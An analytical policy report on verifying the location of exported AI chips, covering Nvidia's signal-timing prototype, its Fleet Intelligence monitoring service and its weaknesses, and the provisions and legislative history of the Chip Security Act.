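Nvidia has built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the signal delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald, citing Brass and Aarne, put the cost at under $1 million to develop the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network. The network range is based on 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which Transformer also attributes to IAPS.

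The "under $1 million" figure has changed meaning. The summary of IAPS's 2024 report says a software-only scheme would likely cost less than that "to set up and maintain for several years", which seems to include operating costs. Later accounts apply the figure to the firmware alone and add the cost of the landmarks separately. The higher total is safer for planning, at least for a worldwide network.

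A smaller scheme could cost less. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, so a network concentrated around a few smuggling routes might need far fewer. Renting existing cloud servers, as the prototype did, would also save money.

Even $12.5 million a year is only about 2.5 percent of the $510 million in servers that the Super Micro defendants allegedly diverted in a few weeks. But neither part of the estimate includes the cost of officers to investigate the chips that fail the check, and BIS is already short of officers. If the system produced thousands of doubtful alerts, investigating them could make it expensive.

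The time needed is also uncertain. James Petrie, a specialist in computing security at the Future of Life Institute and a former firmware engineer at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update wouldn't be much work for Nvidia. IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months, according to Transformer. Industry groups have asked for a full review of technical feasibility first. Petrie's view is credible for writing the firmware, but a rollout also requires installing it on chips that belong to thousands of customers and getting each customer to let the landmarks' traffic through its firewall. No one has published a trial of this.

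### What the result depends on

The signature identifies the chip only as long as the key stays secret. If someone else had a copy, a reply would show where the copy was. According to Petrie, Nvidia's documents place the key on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. But Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract it. They propose using hardware fingerprints instead and report re-identifying chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. Another remedy is stronger physical protection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure hardware for future AI chips and argues that it would make location checks much more trustworthy than on current chips.

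The server's general-purpose processor is a related weak point. Most AI chips can't manage a network connection themselves, so this processor has to pass their messages along. The scheme is sound only if the processor can relay signed messages but not produce them.

A landmark that reported false times, or that wasn't where its operator claimed, would also make the calculation worthless. Combining many landmarks reduces this risk, and the unsigned outline recommends a method that still gives the right answer when some of them are compromised. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the chipmakers run the network. BIS would then depend on records kept by companies that profit from selling more chips, so it would need a way to audit the servers.

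Attackers could also exploit the network between the landmark and the chip. Dorsey writes that they can only add delay, never reduce it, which is true of the limit set by the speed of light in a vacuum. But the tighter, calibrated limits assume ordinary internet routes, and Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an unusually fast route can break that assumption. IAPS's 2024 report goes further, describing delay-based methods as still open to manipulation by moderately and highly advanced adversaries. Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the method "high", which they define as difficult to evade even for well-resourced buyers linked to a state. IAPS's older assessment is better supported, given how little anyone has tested. IAPS also thinks that combining the checks with a registry of chips and their owners would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state groups. That would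 still help a great deal, since many of the known smuggling cases involve brokers and shell companies.

A chip can't reply while it is switched off in a crate, which is when the diversion in the Super Micro case allegedly took place. Some secure data centres keep their machines disconnected from outside networks, so these sites would need inspections or some other check.

Older chips are another gap. The method needs a chip that can sign a challenge and software that makes it do so. TechInformed reports that Nvidia was exploring options for older hardware but planned to offer its own location feature first on its Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation than the previous two generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere. Owners of already smuggled chips have no reason to install the software, so most of the chips in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would probably never reply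 to a landmark. The benefit would come mainly from chips sold after the check was in place.

### What a missed reply proves

A missed reply doesn't show where a chip is. The chip may be in Shenzhen, but it may also be switched off, broken, waiting for installation or behind a firewall that blocks the landmark. Even if it has left its registered site, the owner may have sold it lawfully to a nearby company.

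A missed reply is more suspicious when honest owners' chips rarely miss one. Suppose a seller has exported 100,000 chips, smugglers have diverted 1 percent of them, and none of the diverted chips reply. Suppose also that on any given day 5 percent of the other chips fail to reply for ordinary reasons. Then 5,950 chips are silent that day, including the 1,000 diverted ones, so a silent chip has about a 17 percent chance of having been diverted. If only 0.5 percent of the other chips stay silent for a whole month, a chip that has been silent that long has about a 67 percent chance of having been diverted. The percentages are invented, but they show why one missed reply should lead to another attempt and a long silence to a phone call or a visit.

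Patterns across many chips are more informative. IAPS suggests that regulators watch groups of chips with the same buyer or shipper, and look for chips that have stopped replying. If 2,000 chips from one order go silent in the same week, separate faults in each chip are an unlikely cause, but a power failure at the site could explain it. A sudden, lasting change in a chip's usual reply time is also worth asking about, since it may mean that someone has moved the chip, or only that the internet provider has changed its routes.

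The right response to chips that have never replied is less clear. In the Super Micro case, the servers were supposedly in storage, and Company-1 could have said it hadn't installed them yet. A deadline for the first reply after delivery would have made a check more effective. Company-1 would then have had to connect thousands of working servers or explain why it couldn't, and the replicas couldn't have replied in their place.

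A successful reply shows only that the chip was within a certain distance at that moment. Someone could move it the next day, although the following check should then fail. Like any location check, the reply doesn't show who is renting the chip.

### Privacy compared with GPS

Satellite positioning such as GPS would be far more precise but less secure for this purpose. The chip or its server would work out its own position from satellite signals and report it to the verifier. IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake those signals. Satellite signals also often fail to get through data centre walls.

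GPS is accurate to between about 3 and 100 metres, which is enough to identify a building. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. A circle with a radius of 100 km covers about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Belgium. This lower precision is an advantage for a company that doesn't want outsiders to know exactly where its machines are.

The advantage shrinks when the landmark is close to the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out that the measurement can then be very precise, and landmarks placed in or near major data-centre hubs will often be that close. Even a coarse result can reveal the site if the buyer is known to have only one data centre in the country.

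The paper describes a way to reveal less, in which the device initiates contact with the landmark, possibly anonymously, and works out its own location. It could then send the regulator only a signed statement that it is in an allowed area, which is nearly all a regulator needs to enforce export controls. The H100 would need additional secure hardware to make such a statement trustworthy, so this is an option for later chips.

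Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about what happens inside the chip or what the customer does with it. The check would not reveal the content of the computation, but frequent checks would create a record of when chips were connected and when they moved, and a registry would link each chip to a named owner. IAPS lists detecting large clusters, which might be training AI models, as a possible use of location data. The loss of privacy therefore depends on how often the landmarks check, how long they keep the results, who may see them, and the radius of the circle.

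Avellar and Grunewald propose that the chipmakers' landmarks record the results and that BIS periodically ask exporters or chip owners to run a check. The government would not receive a continuous feed of the results, but the chipmaker would have a record of where its customers' machines are. Some foreign customers may object to this as much as they would to a U.S. agency holding the record.

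## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service

Nvidia already holds records of this kind for some of its customers, through a free service called Fleet Intelligence. Data centres use it to track their Nvidia chips and spot failing ones. Nvidia introduced it as a maintenance tool, but in November 2026 it began requiring some foreign customers to use it to show the U.S. government where their chips are. Because the monitoring program runs on the customer's own servers, a dishonest customer could falsify much of what it reports.

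### What the program collects

The customer installs a small program, the "agent", on each server that contains Nvidia chips. To enrol a server, the customer creates a token, a kind of temporary password, on Nvidia's website and gives it to the agent. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the server then appears on the customer's online dashboard within about one to five minutes. From then on, the agent runs in the background and sends its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages.

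Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists two sets of data. One describes the machine, including its name, operating system, last start-up time and internet addresses, and the model and serial number of each chip. The agent records these details once, and again if they change. The other is telemetry, which the agent collects repeatedly and which covers power draw, temperature, memory use, errors and how busy each part of the chip is. Nvidia gives an ordinary maintenance reason for each item. Serial numbers help with warranty claims, for instance, and a history of memory errors helps an operator decide which chips to retire first.

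The agent only reads data, so it can't switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country. When Nvidia announced the service in December 2025, it repeated that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and said they have no tracking hardware either.

### How the firmware check works

Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the service checks the firmware of each chip that supports attestation. Nvidia described the process when it made the service generally available in May 2026:

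1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements, using a certificate that traces back to Nvidia.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service.
4. That service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware.
5. If they match, the service returns a pass to Fleet Intelligence. Otherwise it returns a fail.

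According to *Usage*, Nvidia's guide to the agent's commands, the agent also stores an address for obtaining a "nonce", a number used only once. This suggests that each check includes a fresh challenge, as in the H100 prototype.

Passing the check is strong evidence that the operator has access to a genuine Nvidia chip with approved firmware, but not of where the chip is. A failure may have an innocent cause, since the check is meant to detect outdated firmware as well as tampering.

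Attestation works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper chips can run the agent without attestation, according to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide. Nvidia's documents are inconsistent about chips older than Hopper. The command guide lists Ampere and Ada Lovelace chips as acceptable for enrolment, but the description published with the agent's code (Nvidia, 2026) lists only Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin.

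The gap matters because Hopper includes the H100 and H200, the chips that Alan Hao Hsu's company smuggled or tried to smuggle. The prototype showed that an H100 can sign a challenge, so Nvidia may be able to extend the check to it. For now, an H100 appears on the dashboard when software on the operator's server reports its serial number, and a serial number is much easier to fake than a signature.

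### From optional tool to requirement

At first, customers could decide for themselves whether to use the service. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out in December 2025 that this might make it ineffective against smugglers, who could simply leave it off. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.)

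In early November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in the service if they wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. It was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

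On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes Nvidia describing the service as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, notes that Bloomberg saw the wider compliance plan as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

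CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers "some" overseas AI cloud providers, so there may be exceptions. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no start date. It is also unclear whether neoclouds must enrol chips they already own or only new ones.

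Even if the requirement covers every foreign neocloud, it leaves out universities, companies that buy chips for their own use and U.S. cloud companies' data centres abroad. It would therefore do nothing about direct purchases by Chinese universities, one of the three pathways that C4ADS identified. A broker could also avoid it by claiming to buy for a manufacturer or a bank.

A case that surfaced on the day of the announcement shows why the requirement's scope matters. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said that the servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. Blackwell chips support attestation, so a neocloud required to enrol them would have had to produce signed replies from servers it no longer had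 or explain why it couldn't. The new requirement wouldn't have applied to any other type of customer.

### What a supplier can enforce

Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. The nearest precedent is Megaspeed, a Singapore company on Nvidia's no-sale list. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel added it after some attempts to inspect shipments were blocked, The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports.

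Losing access to new chips would be a serious punishment for a neocloud that wants to grow, but it would matter much less to a shell company that already has the chips it wanted.

A supplier can impose such conditions within a few weeks, without waiting for a law, in any country where it has customers. But Nvidia often has no contract with the company that will run the chips. Huang conceded at the hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, and traced the problem to "our customers' customers' customer". To reach that buyer, Nvidia would need every seller in the chain to pass the conditions on, and a reseller involved in the smuggling has a strong incentive not to.

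Nvidia also loses revenue whenever it cuts off a customer. On 23 November it said its new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of the board, but a week later it said the officer would report to both Huang and the board. John Busenbark, a management professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Reuters he doubted the officer would meaningfully change oversight of the chief executive, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by making enrolment a condition of some export licences, since Nvidia couldn't then waive the requirement to keep a customer.

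Huang told the committee that Nvidia was deploying Fleet Intelligence to detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. He is clearly right that no company could stop it alone. But so far there is no public evidence that Fleet Intelligence detects or prevents smuggling, because Nvidia hasn't reported a diversion that the service exposed.

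### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia hasn't published a total to compare this with, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of chips the service covers.

Fleet Intelligence probably covers a few percent of Nvidia's data-centre chips at most. Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, has hundreds of thousands of chips, and Nvidia's customers have many more. Coverage of 100,000 chips would be 5 percent of the total if 2 million Nvidia data-centre chips were in use worldwide, and 2 percent if 5 million were. These totals are only illustrations.

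Even knowing the exact share of all chips enrolled would be of little help in assessing smuggling, because the 100,000 may include many chips in American data centres, where diversion is less of a concern. A more useful figure would be the share of chips in high-risk countries that are enrolled, support attestation and are still reporting.

### How the service determines location

Fleet Intelligence could in principle obtain a chip's location from what the operator enters, the server's internet address or the time signals take to arrive. Nvidia's documentation describes only the first two.

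The dashboard groups servers into "compute zones", which may stand for data centres, states or countries. The operator assigns servers to these zones, so a server moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen would still appear in the Kuala Lumpur zone until someone changed the label.

The agent also reports the server's public internet address, which usually indicates the country the server is in. The address is better evidence of location than a label, but an operator can hide a server's move by routing its traffic through a machine in the declared country.

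The list of collected data doesn't include satellite position or signal delay. Nvidia's servers could still time their exchanges with the agent, as Nvidia's optional location software reportedly does, without the agent collecting any extra data. Nvidia hasn't said whether its servers do this, or exactly how it will establish location for a BIS audit.

Without a timed challenge, Nvidia might not notice that an operator is hiding a chip's location. Suppose a Blackwell chip is in Shanghai and its operator relays its messages through Kuala Lumpur. The chip passes the firmware check because it is genuine, its internet address looks Malaysian, and the dashboard shows a healthy server in Malaysia. A timed challenge could expose the relay because Shanghai is about 3,750 km from Kuala Lumpur. A signed reply to a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would take at least 37 milliseconds through fibre, while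 a chip in the same city could reply in a few milliseconds.

### What the data could reveal

If the operator is honest, Fleet Intelligence gives inspectors a current list of the chips at a site, which they often lack. The operator can download the list as a spreadsheet, and an inspector could draw a sample from it to check in person.

The history could be as useful as the list because it would show when a group of chips stopped reporting. Nvidia could also compare the list with its sales records to find chips that a neocloud bought but never enrolled, if Nvidia knew which chips the neocloud had received from resellers. A serial number that appeared at two sites would also warrant investigation.

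The telemetry might also show roughly what kind of work the chips are doing. It records the activity of the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI models, and the traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between chips. If both stayed high across thousands of chips for weeks, the operator or a customer might be training a large model. If the chips were running a finished model for users, their activity would tend to rise and fall with demand during the day. Heavy use of 64-bit arithmetic would point to scientific simulation.

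An analyst could even estimate the amount of computing. Suppose that 1,000 H100s run for 30 days with their tensor cores active 40 percent of the time. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, the total is

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

This is probably too high, because an active tensor core isn't always working at full speed. The total also doesn't show whether the chips trained one large model or fifty small ones.

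The purpose of the work would be even harder to establish. A physics simulation for weather forecasting could produce much the same hardware readings as one for weapons design. Trading Center notes that the service also would not show that an operator had let a different customer use the same server.

### What a dishonest operator could hide

Anyone with full administrative control of the server can stop the agent, unenrol it or make it save its data to local files. Nvidia's command guide explains how to do all three because operators may have legitimate reasons, such as retiring a machine. Any of these actions stops the server from reporting to Nvidia, which at least gives Nvidia a reason to ask why.

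False data would be harder to notice. The agent's code is public, so a skilled operator could alter it to report low utilisation while the chips were training a model. Attestation makes it hard to fake a Blackwell chip because the chip signs its firmware measurements, but Nvidia doesn't describe any similar protection for the telemetry.

Customers, as well as the operator, may be able to interfere, because some cloud companies rent out whole servers and give the customer full control. Such a customer could turn off the agent without the neocloud's help, so the neocloud would have to forbid this in the rental contract and watch for servers that stop reporting.

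The Megaspeed case shows the risk of relying on a supplier's count. In remarks reported in early November 2026, Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. A month later he told senators that some inspections had been blocked and that Nvidia was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had smuggled chips, although it had found no proof. Fleet Intelligence could make counting easier, but Nvidia would still depend on the operator to enrol every chip.

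### What Nvidia and BIS can learn about customers

Accounts differ on whether Nvidia sees the data. Korea JoongAng Daily cited a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence "does not provide data directly to Nvidia". But according to Nvidia's documentation, the agent sends telemetry to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. TechCrunch may have meant that Nvidia's staff don't routinely look at a customer's dashboard. Even so, the data are on Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia says it will collect anonymous information about faults from all users.

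The firmware check can also identify individual chips. Under the terms for a research version of its attestation service, Nvidia collects the customer's internet address and the keys and certificates that distinguish one chip from another. The terms for Fleet Intelligence may differ, but Nvidia needs some of this information to check a chip's signature.

Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its condition, which would exclude a customer's models and files. The data could still be commercially sensitive. Utilisation data shows how many of a neocloud's chips are idle, which could help Nvidia negotiate its next sale to that neocloud. Nvidia also rents out computing through DGX Cloud, so some neoclouds may see it as a competitor. Neoclouds' customers have a privacy interest too, because the telemetry could reveal when one of them started a large training run, even if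 that customer never agreed to share anything with Nvidia.

BIS appears to have no direct access to the service. Under the arrangement Nvidia announced, the neocloud uses it to prove its chips' identity and location during an audit. BIS could also ask Nvidia for information, as it did in 2025 when it requested sales records on Megaspeed. Huang told the Senate committee that Nvidia was committed to sharing information with the U.S. government, so foreign customers have reason to assume that BIS could obtain more than they choose to show it.

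BIS would have good reason to ask, because an operator could edit the spreadsheet before handing it over. A copy directly from Nvidia would avoid that problem, as would signed results from the attestation service. Other software can use these results to confirm that a chip is genuine, according to Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service.

Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, but the customer can change this period. A shorter period protects privacy but could let an operator erase the history of missing chips before an audit. To rely on these records, BIS would need to set a minimum period.

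Nvidia publishes the agent's code so that customers can see what it does. An operator can build the program from the code, save sample output and compare it with Nvidia's list of collected data. The code doesn't show what happens at Nvidia's end, including who looks at the data, whether Nvidia compares them with sales records and whether it times the connection to estimate location. BIS can read the code too, but can't determine from it whether an operator in Malaysia is running the published version or an altered one. The daily check doesn't show this either, because the chip's signed measurements cover its own firmware and configuration and not the agent on the server.

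## The Chip Security Act

Nvidia's monitoring requirement covers only some of its foreign customers, and the company can relax it at any time. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require some form of monitoring for almost every advanced data-centre chip that leaves the United States or changes hands abroad, whoever designed it. The first version, in May 2025, required location verification. By June 2026 the text also allowed inspections, or a company's own declaration that its chips were all accounted for. How much BIS learned would therefore depend on which method it chose for which buyers.

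### Progress through Congress

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the bill on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the House version a week later. The official record of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists four Democrats and three Republicans as co-sponsors.

That July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring new and existing location features to make sure AI chips weren't in countries of concern. Supporters of the bill have since cited the plan. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, says the bill advances the plan "by implementing location verification". He overstates the connection, because the plan only recommended exploring the idea and the bill by then also allowed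 other methods.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors unsealed the Super Micro indictment. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the case gave the bill new urgency. It reports a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports a vote of 42 to 0.

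In June, Huizenga filed a revised text as an amendment to the House's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own version a week earlier.

On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence package. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last necessary approval the day before. Eastland's anonymous sources said the bill had changed only minimally. The negotiators had not yet released the package, both chambers still had to pass it, and the president still had to sign it.

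The bill's chances looked good at that point, since Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. But the Chip Security Act had already got through the stage when administrations usually lobby for final changes.

Huizenga's June text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the most detailed recent guide to what Congress may enact. Even small changes to it could matter, because several of its most important provisions depend on whether Commerce "may" or "shall" act.

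### Which chips and which diversions it covers

The U.S. House amendment covers chips, computers and similar products on BIS's list of advanced computing items if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. That includes the H100 and servers containing it. General-purpose processors are exempt, as are chips that mainly route network traffic. Gaming chips are exempt even if someone installs thousands of them in a data centre, because their makers neither designed nor marketed them for that use.

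The requirement would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so chips already abroad would apparently be exempt until their owners resold them. But BIS would gain the power to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that has been exported, which seems to include older ones.

Each product would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern, meaning a country under a U.S. arms embargo or any other that Commerce adds. The mechanism would therefore only have to show that a chip is outside those countries, without finding its exact position.

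However, the requirement wouldn't cover some diversions. If a Chinese company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur took over servers that BIS had approved for somebody else, the mechanism wouldn't have to detect it, because the servers never left Malaysia. It also wouldn't have to detect a Chinese customer renting the chips over the internet. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders agreed to put in the same defence package, has separate provisions on remote access, according to Eastland.

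A location check alone can't distinguish chips that BIS has licensed for China from chips smuggled there. To tell them apart, BIS would have to match each chip's identity to a licence.

### What counts as a security mechanism

The amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic declarations that all the chips are accounted for, made by a U.S.-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable;
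- signal timing with a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The declarations, which the amendment calls "attestations", rely on a company's word and involve no cryptographic signature from the chip. To use this option, a U.S. company must certify that it has continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could probably do so. The amendment is less clear about a foreign company that Commerce considers reliable, because the continuous-control condition mentions only U.S.-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

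Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence might qualify under the fourth option. Commerce would have to decide whether serial numbers and internet addresses, reported by software that the operator controls, justify significant confidence. Without a timed and signed reply from the chip, they probably don't.

On-site audits are the option most open to abuse, as the alleged use of replicas in the Super Micro case suggests. The amendment doesn't set a minimum sample, require inspectors to switch the machines on, or prevent a company from choosing its own auditor. Commerce could add these requirements in its regulations, since the mechanism has to be reliable. If it didn't, an exporter might satisfy the law with the sort of visit Company-1 allegedly staged.

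Commerce could also require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It might accept declarations from a large U.S. cloud company but require signal timing and surprise inspections for a new buyer in a country with many known diversions. This flexibility could make the law much more effective, but it would give companies a reason to lobby for the easiest option.

It isn't settled who would have to comply. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes a duty on chip manufacturers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official cost estimate of the committee's version, describes a duty on exporters. The June amendment applies the requirement to the product and has Commerce ask the public which categories of people the requirement should bind. The amendment exempts foundries that only make other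 companies' designs. The choice matters because Nvidia can write the software, but often only a reseller has a contract with the company that will run the chips.

### The deadlines

Commerce would have to start assessing possible mechanisms on the day the bill became law, and report to Congress within 210 days of enactment on which ones it planned to propose. Its proposed regulation would be due within 270 days of enactment, and the final rule within a year. Commerce would then have about three months to collect comments on the proposal and revise it, which is tight for a rule affecting data centres around the world.

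The first requirement could use only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law. Methods invented after that could be required only in a second round. Commerce would also have to explain how its regulation would work in countries whose privacy or data-localisation laws might stop an operator from sending information abroad.

The *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it in the U.S. Senate, gave Commerce only 180 days to require location verification and didn't call for an assessment first. IAPS's most optimistic estimate for rolling out signal timing is also six months, so the deadline left no room for delay.

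### Reporting a suspected diversion

Under the U.S. Senate bill, Commerce had to require companies exporting chips under a licence or other authorisation to promptly report any "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had been diverted to the wrong user, or had been tampered with.

Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" a duty to report, so Commerce could leave it out. If Commerce included it, companies would have to report when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip hadn't gone to a destination of concern, or when there was evidence of tampering. They would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

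This trigger would catch cases in which a seller has avoided learning anything, since a missed check would activate it without a tip or other "credible information". It could also produce many false alarms, because honest owners' chips sometimes miss checks. Giving companies a month to investigate should resolve many of these, but it would give smugglers more time, so BIS might want a shorter period for high-risk buyers.

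The June amendment no longer mentions reports about a chip that is in the right country but with the wrong user.

### A record of exported chips

The June amendment would let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user. Commerce could demand the information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. The 2025 bill also allowed such a record, but it let Commerce demand information only from companies with a licence or other authorisation.

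This may be as useful as any of the listed mechanisms, because it would give BIS a registry of chips and their owners, which it now lacks. Resellers and warehouse companies often know where a chip went after its first sale, so the wider power would help BIS track the chip. BIS would still find it difficult to enforce a demand against a foreign reseller with no U.S. business.

Commerce is allowed but not required to keep the record. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expected the committee's version of the bill to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each a year, or $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. They would write regulations, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The CBO did not list investigating thousands of failed checks among their tasks.

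The budget office's estimate also omits most of the cost to companies. Nobody is entitled to an export licence, so the office doesn't count a new licence condition as a mandate. It counts only the duty of unlicensed companies to answer Commerce's questions, which it expects to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold in U.S. law for a significant private-sector mandate.

### How the bill changed

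Most of the changes first appeared in the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025. It extended the first deadline to a year, listed audits and company certifications alongside signal timing, and added a clause about kill switches. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) followed in late August as a discussion draft for that year's defence bill. It was plainly unfinished, since it still contained a bracketed question about what record a company would have to maintain.

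The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 kept the wider choice of methods. The Congressional Budget Office lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as its possible mechanisms.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Draft, August 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report on options after 210 days |
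| What the mechanism must do | Implement location verification | Permit location verification; audits and company certifications count | Show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Mandatory for licence holders | Mandatory for licence holders | At Commerce's discretion |
| Study of further methods | Tamper prevention, workload verification and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Tamper prevention and other methods | Tamper prevention and other methods |
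| Further methods that Commerce favours | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No clause | Nothing requires Commerce to demand them | Nothing directs Commerce to demand them |
| Waiver | None | Seven days' notice to Congress | 30 days' notice to Congress |

Changes to the later study show how much the sponsors narrowed the bill. The U.S. Senate version directed Commerce to examine workload verification (checking what computation a customer runs) and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Both would have extended monitoring well beyond location. The July draft deleted them, and they did not return in August or the following June.

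The June amendment still calls for a study of tamper prevention within two years, with annual updates for three more years. Commerce would have to assess each method's cost, its effect on chip performance, any new vulnerabilities it creates, and the cost of defeating it on a large scale. The last figure would be especially valuable for signal timing, because Avellar and Grunewald disagree with IAPS about how well signal timing would withstand a capable attacker. The study would also cover "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, so Commerce could reconsider workload verification.

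### Whether the methods are ready

Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had said that tracking chips was untested and possibly technically infeasible, according to Eastland. This objection was strong against the May 2025 bill, which would have required location verification within six months. It is weaker against the June 2026 amendment because inspections are already feasible and Commerce would have to recommend technically feasible, cost-effective mechanisms in its assessment.

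Nvidia has also undercut the claim of infeasibility by requiring foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. Signal timing, however, is still untested on a large scale. Commerce could run a trial during the 210-day assessment, although the amendment doesn't require one. A few thousand chips in Singapore and Malaysia would be enough to measure how often honest owners' chips miss a check. Commerce could also hire a team to try to fake the replies.

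The sponsors accepted methods that are easier to defeat, which made the bill simpler to carry out. Commerce could recover some of the lost protection by combining methods, for example by inspecting any site whose chips miss a signal check.

### Back doors and new points of attack

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in its H20, a weaker AI chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way to get around a device's security. The regulator cited calls by U.S. lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips but published no technical evidence of a back door.

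Nvidia denied the allegation. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that a secret control built into hardware would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He did not object to optional software that the user controls.

The Chip Security Act can't have put a back door in the H20, because Congress hadn't passed it. Reber's argument is convincing for hidden hardware controls, but it applies much less to signal timing, which needed no new hardware on the H100. The June amendment also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to a chip.

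Signal timing does add some risk. It needs new software, and operators have to let the landmarks' traffic through their firewalls, which gives attackers two more things to probe. The claim that attackers would then reach a customer's models or data is a prediction, and it depends on how well the chipmaker writes the software. On-site audits avoid this risk because they add nothing to the chip.

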